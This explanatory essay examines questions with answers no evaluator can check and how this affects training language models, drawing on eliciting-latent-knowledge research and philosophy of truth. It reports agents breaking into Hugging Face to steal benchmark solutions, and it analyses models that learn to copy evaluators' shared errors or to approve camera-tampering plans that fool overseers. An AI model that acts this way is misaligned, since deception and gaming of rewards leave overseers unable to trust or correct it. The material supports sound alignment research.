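# Questions with determinate answers that no available evaluator can access

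## What makes a question determinate but out of every evaluator's reach

A determinate question has exactly one correct answer, which the facts fix regardless of anyone's verdict. Some determinate questions have inaccessible answers, meaning that no available evaluator (a person, model or procedure that grades replies) can observe the correct answer or check it directly. Courts and historians have always faced such questions. They are now also a technical problem in artificial intelligence, because developers train language models on grades, and a grade can reflect only what the evaluator could find out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the AI version of the problem its usual name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They asked how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, which is information it holds and uses internally but does not necessarily report.

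### Four questions that nobody can check

In July 2026 a set of OpenAI's agents, language models that act through software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training gave rise to them. If the agents had an aim, the computation that produced the break-in determines what it was. Evaluators can't access any such aim because it is a private state of the model. OpenAI can copy every number inside the model, but there is no agreed way to infer an aim from those numbers. It is also unclear which systems have beliefs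 or aims at all. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, expect a good procedure for ascribing beliefs to identify ones that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations causing the behaviour.

An unrecorded past event can be equally out of reach. Did John Couch Adams, a Cambridge mathematician, give James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, a written position for an undiscovered planet in September 1845? The story seems to have first appeared in a letter that Challis sent to a magazine in October 1846, after astronomers in Berlin had found the planet, Neptune. The one known document is a note found among Adams's papers in 1904. Its date is in someone else's handwriting, and some historians dispute its authenticity. What happened between the two men determines the answer, but the evidence that would settle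 it was either lost or never written down.

Another example is the counterfactual question of whether Challis would have recognised Neptune with an up-to-date star map. He began searching for the planet in July 1846 and, according to Scientific American, saw it twice that August without recognising it. He didn't have such a map, although one had recently been printed in Berlin. If anything fixes the answer, it is facts about his telescope, his working routine and the map. But he never searched with that map, so there are no traces of such a search for anyone to examine, then or later.

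Some questions are out of reach because their answers depend on events too far in the future for any evaluator to observe. One example is whether the spent nuclear fuel that the company Posiva is preparing to bury at Onkalo, on the Finnish island of Olkiluoto, will release more than some stated amount of radioactivity at the surface within 100,000 years. STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, gave the site a favourable safety assessment in August 2026. It considered a period of at least 100,000 years and as long as a million, according to Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026) reports that the government granted the operating licence on 22 October. Burials should continue into the 2120s before the operator seals the tunnels. In an article carried by TerraDaily, a Posiva chemist said that after 100,000 years the fuel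 would be about as radioactive as the ore it came from. The copper, clay, rock and groundwater will determine whether the repository stays within the stated limit, but the people who have to decide whether to use it cannot wait 100,000 years to find out.

### Costly questions, vague questions and questions of approval

A question can be hard to answer and still be within an evaluator's reach. To find out whether the weld on a particular Onkalo canister has a flaw, Posiva has to examine it with induced currents and ultrasound, but then it has an answer. The question of how the repository will perform in the long term has also taken a lot of work. STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) puts the work of the agency and its outside experts on the project since 2000 at more than 250 person-years. All of that work went into documents,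 analyses and inspections that exist now. Ten times as much work might improve the forecast, but it still would not allow anyone to observe the repository in the year 90,000.

"Is the repository safe?" is a vague question because it has no single answer until somebody specifies an amount of radioactivity, a place and a period. Two engineers could agree about the future of every canister and still disagree about whether to call the repository safe. The dispute over whether Adams deserves to share credit for discovering Neptune with Urbain Le Verrier, the Paris astronomer whose calculations guided the Berlin search, is partly vague in the same way. Much of it depends on what counts as discovering something, and finding a missing letter would not settle that.

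Some questions are settled by approval itself. Onkalo has an operating licence because the government granted one. Many of the things people want from language models work the same way. If the question is which of two summaries a user prefers, that user's label (the evaluator's recorded verdict on an answer) captures all there is to know. But whether Onkalo's canisters will leak does not depend on anyone's verdict.

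For a question to be out of reach, it is enough that the evaluators cannot find out the answer by the time they have to grade a reply. None of the four questions therefore requires taking a position in the philosophical dispute over truths that are unknowable in principle.

### Access depends on who is asking, and when

The discovery of Neptune shows how an answer can become accessible to an evaluator without the underlying fact changing. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to explain the difference between observable and latent variables. When an agent, human or artificial, makes a decision, the variables it can access immediately are observable for it, and all others are latent. Astronomers had inferred the existence and position of another planet from irregularities in Uranus's path, so that planet was a latent variable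 in their model of the solar system. Then Johann Gottfried Galle pointed the Berlin telescope at the place Le Verrier had calculated, found the planet and corrected its position by about one degree. NASA's *175 Years Ago* dates this to the night of 23–24 September 1846, a day later than Friedl and colleagues do. In their diagrams, arrows run into a decision from everything the agent can observe, and the telescope adds one arrow, to Galle's decision only.

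Neptune's history is less tidy than the diagram. Before telescopes existed, no astronomer could have checked for a planet that faint. By the summer of 1846, the answer was hard to get but within reach of anyone with a good telescope, a recent star map and some patience. Galileo had drawn Neptune as a star in the winter of 1612–13, and Challis, as we saw, observed it without recognizing it. So an observer had to be able to identify the planet as well as see it.

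Friedl and colleagues make much the same point with a drone that streams camera pictures and laser distance measurements to a human operator. The drone and the operator receive the same data, but the operator cannot interpret the laser measurements, and the drone's software may infer the shape of the objects ahead far more accurately. A model can therefore have an advantage over its evaluators either because it receives information they lack or because it draws better inferences from information they share.

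In Christiano and colleagues' central example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by searching for sequences of actions whose predicted camera footage looks good to a human. With some of those sequences, the footage would look fine because a thief had tampered with the camera. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is a plain question about a physical object, but the human has only the footage to go on. To predict that footage correctly, the system has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The model then contains information from which the answer could be worked out, even though no evaluator can access the answer.

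### What training rewards

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. In the first stage of training, developers feed it passages that people have written and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually comes next more probable. The model therefore learns to imitate what people write, which is a mixture of truth, error and opinion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", whose presence in the training text is evidence of little more than that someone wrote it. The LessWrong post *Article Review* describes an extreme case, in which a model writes in Danish that it speaks no Danish, because that is the more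 probable continuation.

The next stage trains the model on answers. In one version, the evaluator supplies the answer to each question as a label, and training makes that answer more probable. In another, the model produces several answers, the evaluator (or a second model that predicts the evaluator's verdicts) gives each a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In both versions, training adjusts the weights using something that a person or an instrument recorded.

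For these questions, the training target, which is what the developers want the answers to match, differs from the training signal, which is the observable quantity that training rewards. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. For a question about the temperature in the report, the developers can give a reward of 1 if the answer equals the reported figure and 0 otherwise, so target and signal coincide. Suppose they also want to know whether the sun was shining, which no station measured. Sunshine affects the temperature, so a good model may guess well whether the sun was shining, but the reward cannot depend directly on whether it was. The developers can reward only agreement with something they have, such as their own guess.

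Perfect labels don't remove the ambiguity. In another of their examples, a human engineer labels pieces of program code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model that predicts whether the code is correct and a model that predicts what the engineer would say receive identical rewards. Their predictions differ only on code whose flaw is too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about this kind of training. Christiano and colleagues draw the same distinction between what a human should believe and what the human would believe after watching the footage.

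People who write rules for AI face the same problem. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid falsehoods, but nobody knows everything that is false. They therefore propose forbidding statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. People can try to enforce that standard, but because it depends on evidence, a statement can meet it and still be false.

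### Truthful and honest

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches what the speaker takes to be most probable. In the notation of Friedl and colleagues, for a question about a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is truthful when *Y* = *y*, and honest when, for every alternative value *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the speaker observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the speaker observes),

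where the probabilities come from the speaker's own model of the world, right or wrong.

Honesty, which is saying what one believes, can differ from truthfulness, which is saying what is true. Take the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to decide whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, he repeats their mistake in good faith, so he is honest but untruthful. A second referee has linesmen who never err, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them and rules against their report. He is also honest but untruthful, this time because of his own false belief. If he repeated their call to avoid a row, despite his suspicions, he would be truthful but dishonest.

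Evans and colleagues use "honest" a little differently, for a system that asserts only what it believes. The two definitions give different results for a speaker who assigns three possibilities 40%, 30% and 30%. Naming the 40% option is honest as a best guess, but the speaker thinks that option is probably false and can hardly be said to believe it. Evans and colleagues would also count silence as honest, and they point out that a system that never states anything is trivially both honest and truthful.

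Rewarding truth can produce honest behaviour. If an infallible video review checks each of a referee's calls after the match and pays him for the correct ones, his best policy is to say what he thinks most likely. This doesn't work for inaccessible answers, because no review can check them. Rewarding honesty directly is no easier, since a model's beliefs are usually hidden from its developers. Evans and colleagues add that a developer who wanted a system free to lie could build one that is hard to interpret, and that training might favour such a system if lying earned more reward.

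### Paying for an honest probability

Forecasters often give a probability instead of a flat assertion. A proper scoring rule sets a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports their real probability. The best-known example comes from the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. Let *r* be the reported probability of sunshine, and let *o* be 1 if the sun shone and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared error (*r* − *o*)², and the forecaster receives 1 − (*r* − *o*)².

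Suppose she really thinks the probability is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she expects

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.637 + 0.153 = 0.79.

If she exaggerates and reports 1, she gets 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, for an expected payment of 0.70. If she hedges and reports 0.5, she gets 0.75 whatever happens. In general, if the real probability is *p* and she reports *r*, her expected payment is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on her report, so she maximizes her expected payment only by reporting *r* = *p*.

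Friedl and colleagues note that a proper scoring rule takes the true outcome, *o*, as an input, so it cannot be used to pay anyone for a forecast about Onkalo in the year 90,000. Suppose a forecaster gives a serious leak a probability of 20% but sees only a 2% chance that an expert panel will rule that one occurred. If the panel's ruling replaces the true outcome as *o*, the forecaster maximizes their expected payment by reporting 2%. The rule still works as designed, but it now elicits a forecast of the panel's ruling. Friedl and colleagues also note that a scoring rule motivates forecasters by paying for each forecast, whereas developers want a language model to keep answering honestly after training, when it receives no reward.

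### The withheld-answer test

Nobody can score a method on questions with inaccessible answers, so nearly all the experimental evidence on the subject comes from questions whose answers the researchers already have. They hide these answers from the judge or the training procedure, run the method, and compare its output with the hidden answers.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give a clear example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then tested whether a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, still encoded the right answer when the output was wrong. They did this with probes, small classifiers that read a property from the activations. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly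 chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between prompts on which the model answers truthfully and prompts on which it does not. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%.

That result is evidence about knowledge a model does not report, but Mallen and colleagues could calculate the 75% only because they also had the answers to the harder questions. Recovery fell as the questions got harder, and an experiment of this design cannot measure how far it falls when the experimenters don't know the answers. The experimenters also created the model's errors and used a keyword to trigger them. A model that learned to give false answers during ordinary training might not keep the true ones in a form that is as easy to read.

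The experimenters have to use a judge who knows less than they do. If the judge knew as much, a model that merely predicts the judge's verdicts would score as well as one that reports the facts. But the judge's ignorance is artificial, and the test cannot measure how closely it resembles real ignorance.

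## Whether a fact nobody can check is still a fact, and a legitimate training target

Calling a question determinate assumes that the facts can settle it even if nobody ever finds out how. This is a form of realism, the view that a statement can be true even if no evidence for it exists or ever will. Such realists usually also accept bivalence, the principle that every non-vague statement is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) gives the example "Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon." If the realists are right, that statement is true or false, and so is the statement that Adams gave Challis a written position for Neptune. If they are wrong, some questions that developers want a model to answer truthfully may have no true answer.

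### Peirce and the lost facts of history

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce tried to define truth in terms of inquiry, as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light. Scientists who measure it by different methods may disagree at first, but their results converge as they improve their methods.

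Peirce then asked whether his own definition implied that the small, forgotten facts of history and the lost books of the ancients do not exist, because nobody can recover them. He replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that any clear question would stay unsolved if investigation went far enough. He added that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of, and that nobody can guess what another ten thousand or a billion years of science would reveal.

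But the stars are a poor comparison for a lost conversation, because their light was still arriving and scientists only had to learn how to read it. If no trace remains of what passed between Adams and Challis, a billion years of inquiry will not recover it. Peirce himself called the convergence of inquiry a "great hope", which does not guarantee that each lost fact has an answer in his sense.

His definition separates truth from any verdict people actually reach. He allowed that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as humanity lasts. That still wouldn't make it true, because he defined truth as what investigation would reach if carried far enough.

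### Dummett's challenge

The philosopher Michael Dummett asked what it could mean to understand a statement whose truth nobody could ever recognise. A child learns "it is raining" from people who say it when they can see rain. Nobody can teach "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock" that way, because speakers can never see that it is true. So how does anyone learn what it would mean for the sentence to be true even though nobody can tell?

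He also asked how speakers could show that they have this idea. As *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"* explains, I can show that I understand a statement by agreeing when the evidence supports it, disagreeing when the evidence goes against it, and saying "I don't know" when there is none. None of these responses requires a grasp of truth that goes beyond evidence. Dummett's anti-realist concludes that learning a language is learning when we are justified in asserting things. On this view, if nothing would justify either a statement or its denial, we have no right to assume that one of them is true.

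Realists reply that we understand the sentence about Socrates because we know its words and how they combine, whether or not anyone observed the sneeze. Anti-realists can accept this account but say it doesn't show that a sentence can be true when nobody could tell whether it is.

A better reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is that people ordinarily accept "or" statements without knowing which option is true. They say that one of a million lottery tickets will win, though they can't say which. The number of dinosaurs that ever lived was either odd or even, although nobody will ever know which. Anyone who accepts this has some idea of how a statement could be true without anybody finding out. The argument assumes that there was a definite number of dinosaurs, and a determined anti-realist can refuse to accept that. But most people would find that assumption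 much harder to give up than a theory about how we learn language.

### Truth-value links and the vanishing past

Realists have a more specific answer to Dummett about statements about the past. Suppose that in 1969 he truly says, "I am in my college room." In 1970, the statement "Dummett was in his college room a year ago" must then be true. This connection is called a truth-value link. In the guide's example, a bomb falls on Oxford in December 1969 and destroys all the evidence of his movements. The link still holds because it depends on where he was, not on what evidence survives. Realists say that when we learn the past tense, we learn how a statement can be true after the evidence for it has gone.

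Dummett developed an anti-realist answer in his 1969 paper "The Reality of the Past". According to *The reality of the past* (2023), a lecture handout on that paper, the anti-realist accepts the link but always applies it from the present. While she can see Dummett in his room, she can say that a statement next year that he was there will be true, because she is relying on today's evidence. If that evidence has gone by next year, she will have no grounds for saying that he was there or that he wasn't. If a realist objects that she once had the evidence and has forgotten it, she will ask what evidence there is now for that claim.

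This position is consistent, but strangely, it implies that if present traces are what make statements about the past true, an event stops being real when its last trace disappears. If a thief destroyed all the evidence of a theft and then forgot about it, it would no longer be true that he stole anything. Dummett never liked this result. Moretti's *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past* describes how Dummett tried to avoid it in work published in 2004 and 2005.

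Part of Dummett's later argument uses the bridges of Königsberg. Euler proved that nobody could cross all of them without crossing at least one twice. In Dummett's example, an observer at each bridge leaves as soon as a walker crosses it, and later reports the crossing without giving the time. Together, the reports establish that the walker crossed every bridge, so he must have crossed some bridge twice, although nobody is in a position to confirm this by observation. Dummett concluded that truth has to include what someone could have verified at the time. On his revised account, a statement about an observable event is true if an observer in the right place at the right time would have observed it.

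That account no longer requires a surviving trace. But Dummett still refused to assume that there is always a definite fact about what such an observer would have seen. Moretti argues that the past therefore still vanishes. If a cat kills a parrot and all the evidence later disappears, Dummett has no grounds for saying that an observer would have seen anything definite. Moretti argues that anyone who replies that losing the evidence doesn't change what the cat did is assuming the realism that Dummett was trying to do without.

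### Fitch's proof

Many anti-realists hold that every truth is knowable, meaning that somebody could know it at some time. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that threatens this claim. An anonymous referee had sent it to him in 1945. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) reports that the referee was Alonzo Church.

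In the proof below, K*p* means "somebody, at some time, knows that *p*", ◇ means "it is possible that", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

1. For every statement *q*, if *q* is true then ◇K*q*. (This is the claim that every truth is knowable.)
2. *p* ∧ ¬K*p*. (Suppose that *p* is a truth that nobody ever knows.)
3. ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). (Line 2 is itself a truth, so by line 1 somebody could know it.)
4. K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). (Suppose that somebody does know it.)
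5. K*p* ∧ K¬K*p*. (Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves of it.)
6. K*p* ∧ ¬K*p*. (Knowledge is factive, meaning that people can know only what is true, so the second half of line 5 gives ¬K*p*.)
7. ¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). (Line 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false.)
8. ¬◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). (Lines 4 to 7 used logic alone, so line 7 is true necessarily.)
9. Lines 3 and 8 contradict each other.

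The proof uses only the principles about knowledge in lines 5 and 6, standard rules of logic, and the two routine rules about necessity that give line 8. It shows that if there is even one truth that nobody ever knows, then some truths are unknowable. So anyone who holds that all truths are knowable must also hold that every truth is known by somebody at some time.

Fitch's proof works because discovering an unknown truth stops it from being unknown. Suppose a jar holds an even number of coins, and someone melts them down before anybody counts them. Nobody could know both that the number was even and that nobody ever knows this. But anyone could have counted the coins. The proof therefore refutes the claim that every truth is knowable, but it doesn't show that ordinary lost facts are beyond all possible knowledge.

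### Three replies to Fitch

Timothy Williamson pointed out that anti-realists can avoid the final conclusion by adopting intuitionistic logic. This logic comes from a school of mathematics that equates truth with having a proof, and in it "*p*" doesn't follow from "not not *p*". Fitch's contradiction then shows only that if *p* is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it, which doesn't imply that somebody does.

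But the same logic also yields "if nobody ever knows that *p*, then not *p*." Nobody ever knows that the number of melted coins was even, so it was not even. Nobody ever knows that it was not even, so it is not the case that it was not even. To escape this contradiction, the intuitionist has to deny that there are any questions that nobody ever settles, while adding that not every question gets settled. Those two claims are compatible in intuitionistic logic. Dummett was willing to accept consequences of this kind, which may be tolerable in mathematics but are much harder to believe about a jar of coins.

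Neil Tennant replies by restricting the claim. He says a truth is knowable provided that supposing somebody knows it doesn't lead to a contradiction. Line 4 does lead to one, so his principle no longer covers the statement in line 2, and the proof stops. Critics have said the only reason for this restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant answers that realists and anti-realists disagree about whether the world contains facts that are unknowable for some more substantial reason, not about such peculiar statements.

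That answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but Brogaard and Salerno found another route to the contradiction. Suppose that *p* is true and nobody ever knows it. By Tennant's principle, somebody could know it. Suppose also that whoever knows something knows that somebody knows it. Then it is possible to know that somebody knows *p*. If, as Tennant agrees, the principle should also guarantee that what is knowable is true, somebody does know *p* after all. An anti-realist can reject the added assumption, since people plausibly know things without knowing that they know them. But Brogaard and Salerno have related arguments that don't need it, so the restriction alone may not be enough.

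Dorothy Edgington instead proposed a different meaning of "knowable" for anti-realists. On her version, if *p* is actually true, then in some possible situation somebody knows that *p* is true in the actual one. In the actual situation nobody counts the coins, but in another possible situation somebody does, and she might also know how things would have gone if she had not. She could then know that, in our situation, the number was even and nobody counted. No contradiction follows, because she has this knowledge in a different situation from the one it is about.

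Williamson objects that this person has no way of thinking about our situation in particular. When she says "actually", she refers to her own situation, and nothing that happens in ours can affect her. Edgington argues that she may share the relevant history with us. This works fairly well for the coins, whose number was fixed before anyone could count them, but it is less convincing for facts that depend on what happened after the two situations diverged.

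### Which questions stay in dispute

Anti-realists tie truth to what somebody could find out, which is much more than a particular group of evaluators can find out before grading an answer. Anyone who opened Christiano and colleagues' vault could see whether the diamond was there. An engineer who labels a program may be unable to see a flaw that is obvious to a better engineer. In a passage Moretti quotes, Dummett himself accepted that if we have an effective way of deciding whether something is happening here and now, we may say that it either is happening or isn't, even if we never look.

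An anti-realist can therefore agree that many of the questions that cause trouble in training have answers. The same goes for Onkalo if the test is what any possible observer could establish, since somebody with a radiation detector could check for a leak in the year 90,000. It also goes for Adams's note, since Adams and Challis would both have known whether he handed it over. Dummett was more cautious about these two questions. His later account allows a statement about the past or future to be true without present evidence, but he would not assume that it must be either true or false.

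The dispute over counterfactuals is wider, because realists as well as anti-realists can doubt whether there is a fact about what Challis would have done with a better star map. Peirce wrote in 1878 that what would happen in circumstances that never arise is not a question of fact, and Dummett thought that even the most resolute realist would not claim that every such question has a definite answer. Whether language models have determinate beliefs and aims is also open, but not simply because such states would be private. As Peirce said, what somebody dreamt doesn't depend on what anyone thinks he dreamt.

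None of these views gives developers a reason to treat the evaluator's verdict as the truth. Peirce held that reality is independent of what "any finite number of men" may think about it. Even the anti-realist of Dummett's 1969 paper, who thinks the past depends on present evidence, can say that an evaluator overlooked or misread some of that evidence. If she thinks a question has no answer, she would want the model to decline to answer rather than guess what the evaluator believes.

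### Estimating a number that nobody sees

Even if a question has an answer, it may seem pointless to train a model towards something that nobody can observe. But statisticians routinely aim at quantities they never see. Suppose a biologist wants to know how many fish live in a lake. She nets 100 of them, tags them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80 fish and finds that 8 have tags. If tagged fish are as likely to end up in the net as the others, about a tenth of the fish in the lake have tags, so her estimate is

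100 × 80 / 8 = 1,000.

She can't compare this with the true number, but she can work out how well her method performs. If the lake held 1,000 fish, roughly four in five catches of 80 would include between 5 and 11 tagged fish, which gives estimates between about 730 and 1,600. With catches of 400, roughly four in five estimates would fall between 870 and 1,180. She can do the same calculation for any number of fish. If the errors are small enough across all the numbers she considers plausible, she has a reason to trust the method.

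In the terms of the previous section, the number of fish is her target and the number of tags is her signal. Her data don't include the target, but she can argue that her method will usually give an answer close to it. Developers can treat the truth about an inaccessible answer as a training target in the same way. They need an argument that the reward they can give will lead the model to the truth, even if that reward doesn't depend on the truth directly.

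That argument is reliable only if its assumptions are true. Suppose that being caught has made the tagged fish wary, so that each is half as likely as an untagged fish to enter the net. The biologist would then expect the same 8 tags in a catch of 80 from a lake with only 550 fish. The 100 tagged fish would be caught as often as 50 untagged ones, and the lake has 450 untagged fish, so tagged fish would make up 50 out of every 500 caught, or a tenth. She can't tell from her catch which of the two lakes she has. She could watch tagged fish in a tank to see whether they avoid nets, but then she would have to assume that fish behave the same way in a lake. And if some fish never enter a net, no number of catches will reveal them.

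Developers who rely on withheld-answer tests can observe a method such as Mallen and colleagues' probe only on questions where somebody has the answers. They have to assume that it behaves the same way on questions whose answers nobody has.

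## Why more labels do not solve the problem

If tagged fish avoid nets, netting more fish would make the biologist's estimate more precise but would not correct its bias. Collecting more labels has the same limitation. People who label the same question make some errors at random and share others, for instance because they all look at the same misleading evidence. More labels average out the random errors but leave the shared ones.

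### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose developers have 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each labeller is right 80% of the time on 900 of them. On the other 100, the evidence misleads people, as footage from a doctored camera would, and each labeller is right only 10% of the time. One labeller can expect to get 720 + 10 = 730 questions right, or 73%.

Now suppose that three people label each question independently and the developers take the majority answer. It is correct if all three are right or exactly two are. For an ordinary question the probability of this is

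0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

and for a misleading one it is

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028.

The same calculation for larger groups gives these expected results:

| Labellers per question | Ordinary questions right (of 900) | Misleading questions right (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 10 | 73% |
| 3 | 806 | 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 848 | 1 | 85% |
| 11 | 890 | 0 | 89% |
| Ever more | approaches 900 | approaches 0 | approaches 90% |

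Accuracy never exceeds 90%, and adding labellers reduces the number of misleading questions answered correctly, from ten with a single labeller to none with a majority vote among many.

Filtering out the questions on which labellers disagree would increase the share of wrong labels here, because people agree more on the misleading questions, where 90% of them give the same wrong answer. If the developers had 11 labellers and kept only the questions on which at least ten agreed, they would keep about 290 ordinary questions and 70 misleading ones. About 19% of the remaining labels would be wrong, compared with 11% before the filter.

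Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 labels from a very large majority, and 100 of them are wrong because the evidence misled people. A model that gives the correct answers matches only 900 labels, while one that can tell which evidence misleads people, and answers as they would, matches all 1,000. Training therefore rewards the model for copying the shared mistake.

The same thing happens with one labeller per question. The model can't predict random slips, so it does best by giving the most probable label each time, which matches 720 + 90 = 810 labels, while the correct answers would match 730. The model is right about 900 questions even though only 73% of the labels it learned from were right, because with enough questions it averages out the random errors by itself. More labels per question would speed this up without changing what the model learns.

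Christiano and colleagues agree that a model can earn more reward by copying any systematic error in the data, but are fairly optimistic about cleaning the data. They suggest penalising an answer only when a human is confident that another one is better, training an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the result. They also think some errors would be harmless if training already favoured honest models. If training needed only 10,000 examples to find an honest model, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

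In the example, labellers with a good critic might decline to label the 100 misleading questions. The remaining labels could then be almost perfect, but none would cover the kind of question that people get wrong.

### Two ways to answer questions about the vault

Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment about the diamond in the vault shows what can go wrong even with perfect labels. The AI that guards the diamond searches for plans using a network called the predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, the predictor works out what will happen and outputs the footage to expect. The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about events in the vault. They train the reporter only on cases that people fully understand. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, so people notice any attempt to tamper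 with the camera and every label is correct.

Two very different reporters would score perfectly. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond at the points inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the general version an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator might be a machine.

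The two reporters disagree only when a stronger AI finds a plan that fools people. If the plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Developers who rely on the simulator would then approve the plan, so the AI's search would keep favouring plans that deceive them.

### Better-informed labellers

Christiano and colleagues try to separate the two reporters with better data. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label then contradicts the answer of a reporter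 that imitates the observer.

But a reporter would pass if it imitated a more thorough person who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands, such as an unknown way of corrupting a computer's memory.

The developers could next give the labellers AI assistants that carry out research and explain the results honestly. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation that people can follow. They give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. A model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train. The vault's AI could therefore have information that the assistants can't discover with the same amount of computation, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed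 human would leave it out.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately use a severe standard, rejecting a training method if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They show that better labels don't guarantee a direct translator, but not how often training would produce a simulator instead.

Training may not favour the translator, even though the predictor has already worked out what happened and the translator only has to put it into words. ARC, the research centre that published the thought experiment, considers this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's to be the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. They imagine people in that world who see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of a few kinds of object that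 move and collide. A translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about how the objects behave, and the description of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler, and a preference for simple models would favour it.

### A formal version

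Friedl and colleagues restate the problem using causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards, and arrows show what depends on what. For a labelled question, the diagram includes the true answer *Y*, the model's answer *D* and the evaluator's verdict *E*, which is the evaluator's best guess about *Y*. The reward is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

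Their theorems are about agents that adapt to new conditions. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them. Suppose developers check a weather model's answers against a second station, and the model learns that its own station's wind gauge has jammed at zero. If it is robustly capable, it stops answering "no wind" and estimates the wind from its other measurements and how windy the place usually is.

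All the theorems assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question asks for the value of exactly one of them, and that the model is not mistaken about what it observes. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the diagram has a single decision and a single reward, that nothing the answer influences goes on to influence the reward, and that there are at least two sets of conditions for which no one policy is best. Even then, the two theorems hold only for "almost all" such diagrams.

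Theorem 4.1, the encouraging result, applies when the model's observations settle the answer. Friedl and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the observations giving the true value a probability of 1, excluding observations that have no chance of occurring. There is then some level of capability above which the model's best guess is always correct. Above that level, honest and truthful policies are the same, so rewarding true answers rewards honest ones. But few hard questions meet this condition. Figures for temperature, rainfall and wind don't settle whether the sun was shining, and nothing a model could observe today settles what Onkalo will release in the year 90,000.

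Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the model observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable true answer. In that case, every agent that is robustly capable in training is dishonest, because it earns the most reward by giving the verdict it expects from the evaluator. The proof that the agent doesn't believe this answer uses the result behind Theorem 4.1, so it also requires that the observations settle the question.

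In the example of the 1,000 questions, a model that can tell that the evidence is misleading can learn the shared errors but not the random ones. However, the theorem describes agents that earn the highest possible reward, and real training usually does not produce such agents.

Theorem 5.2 deals with perfect labels. It makes these assumptions:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under any of the training conditions, but does make some under at least one other set of conditions.
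- The training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

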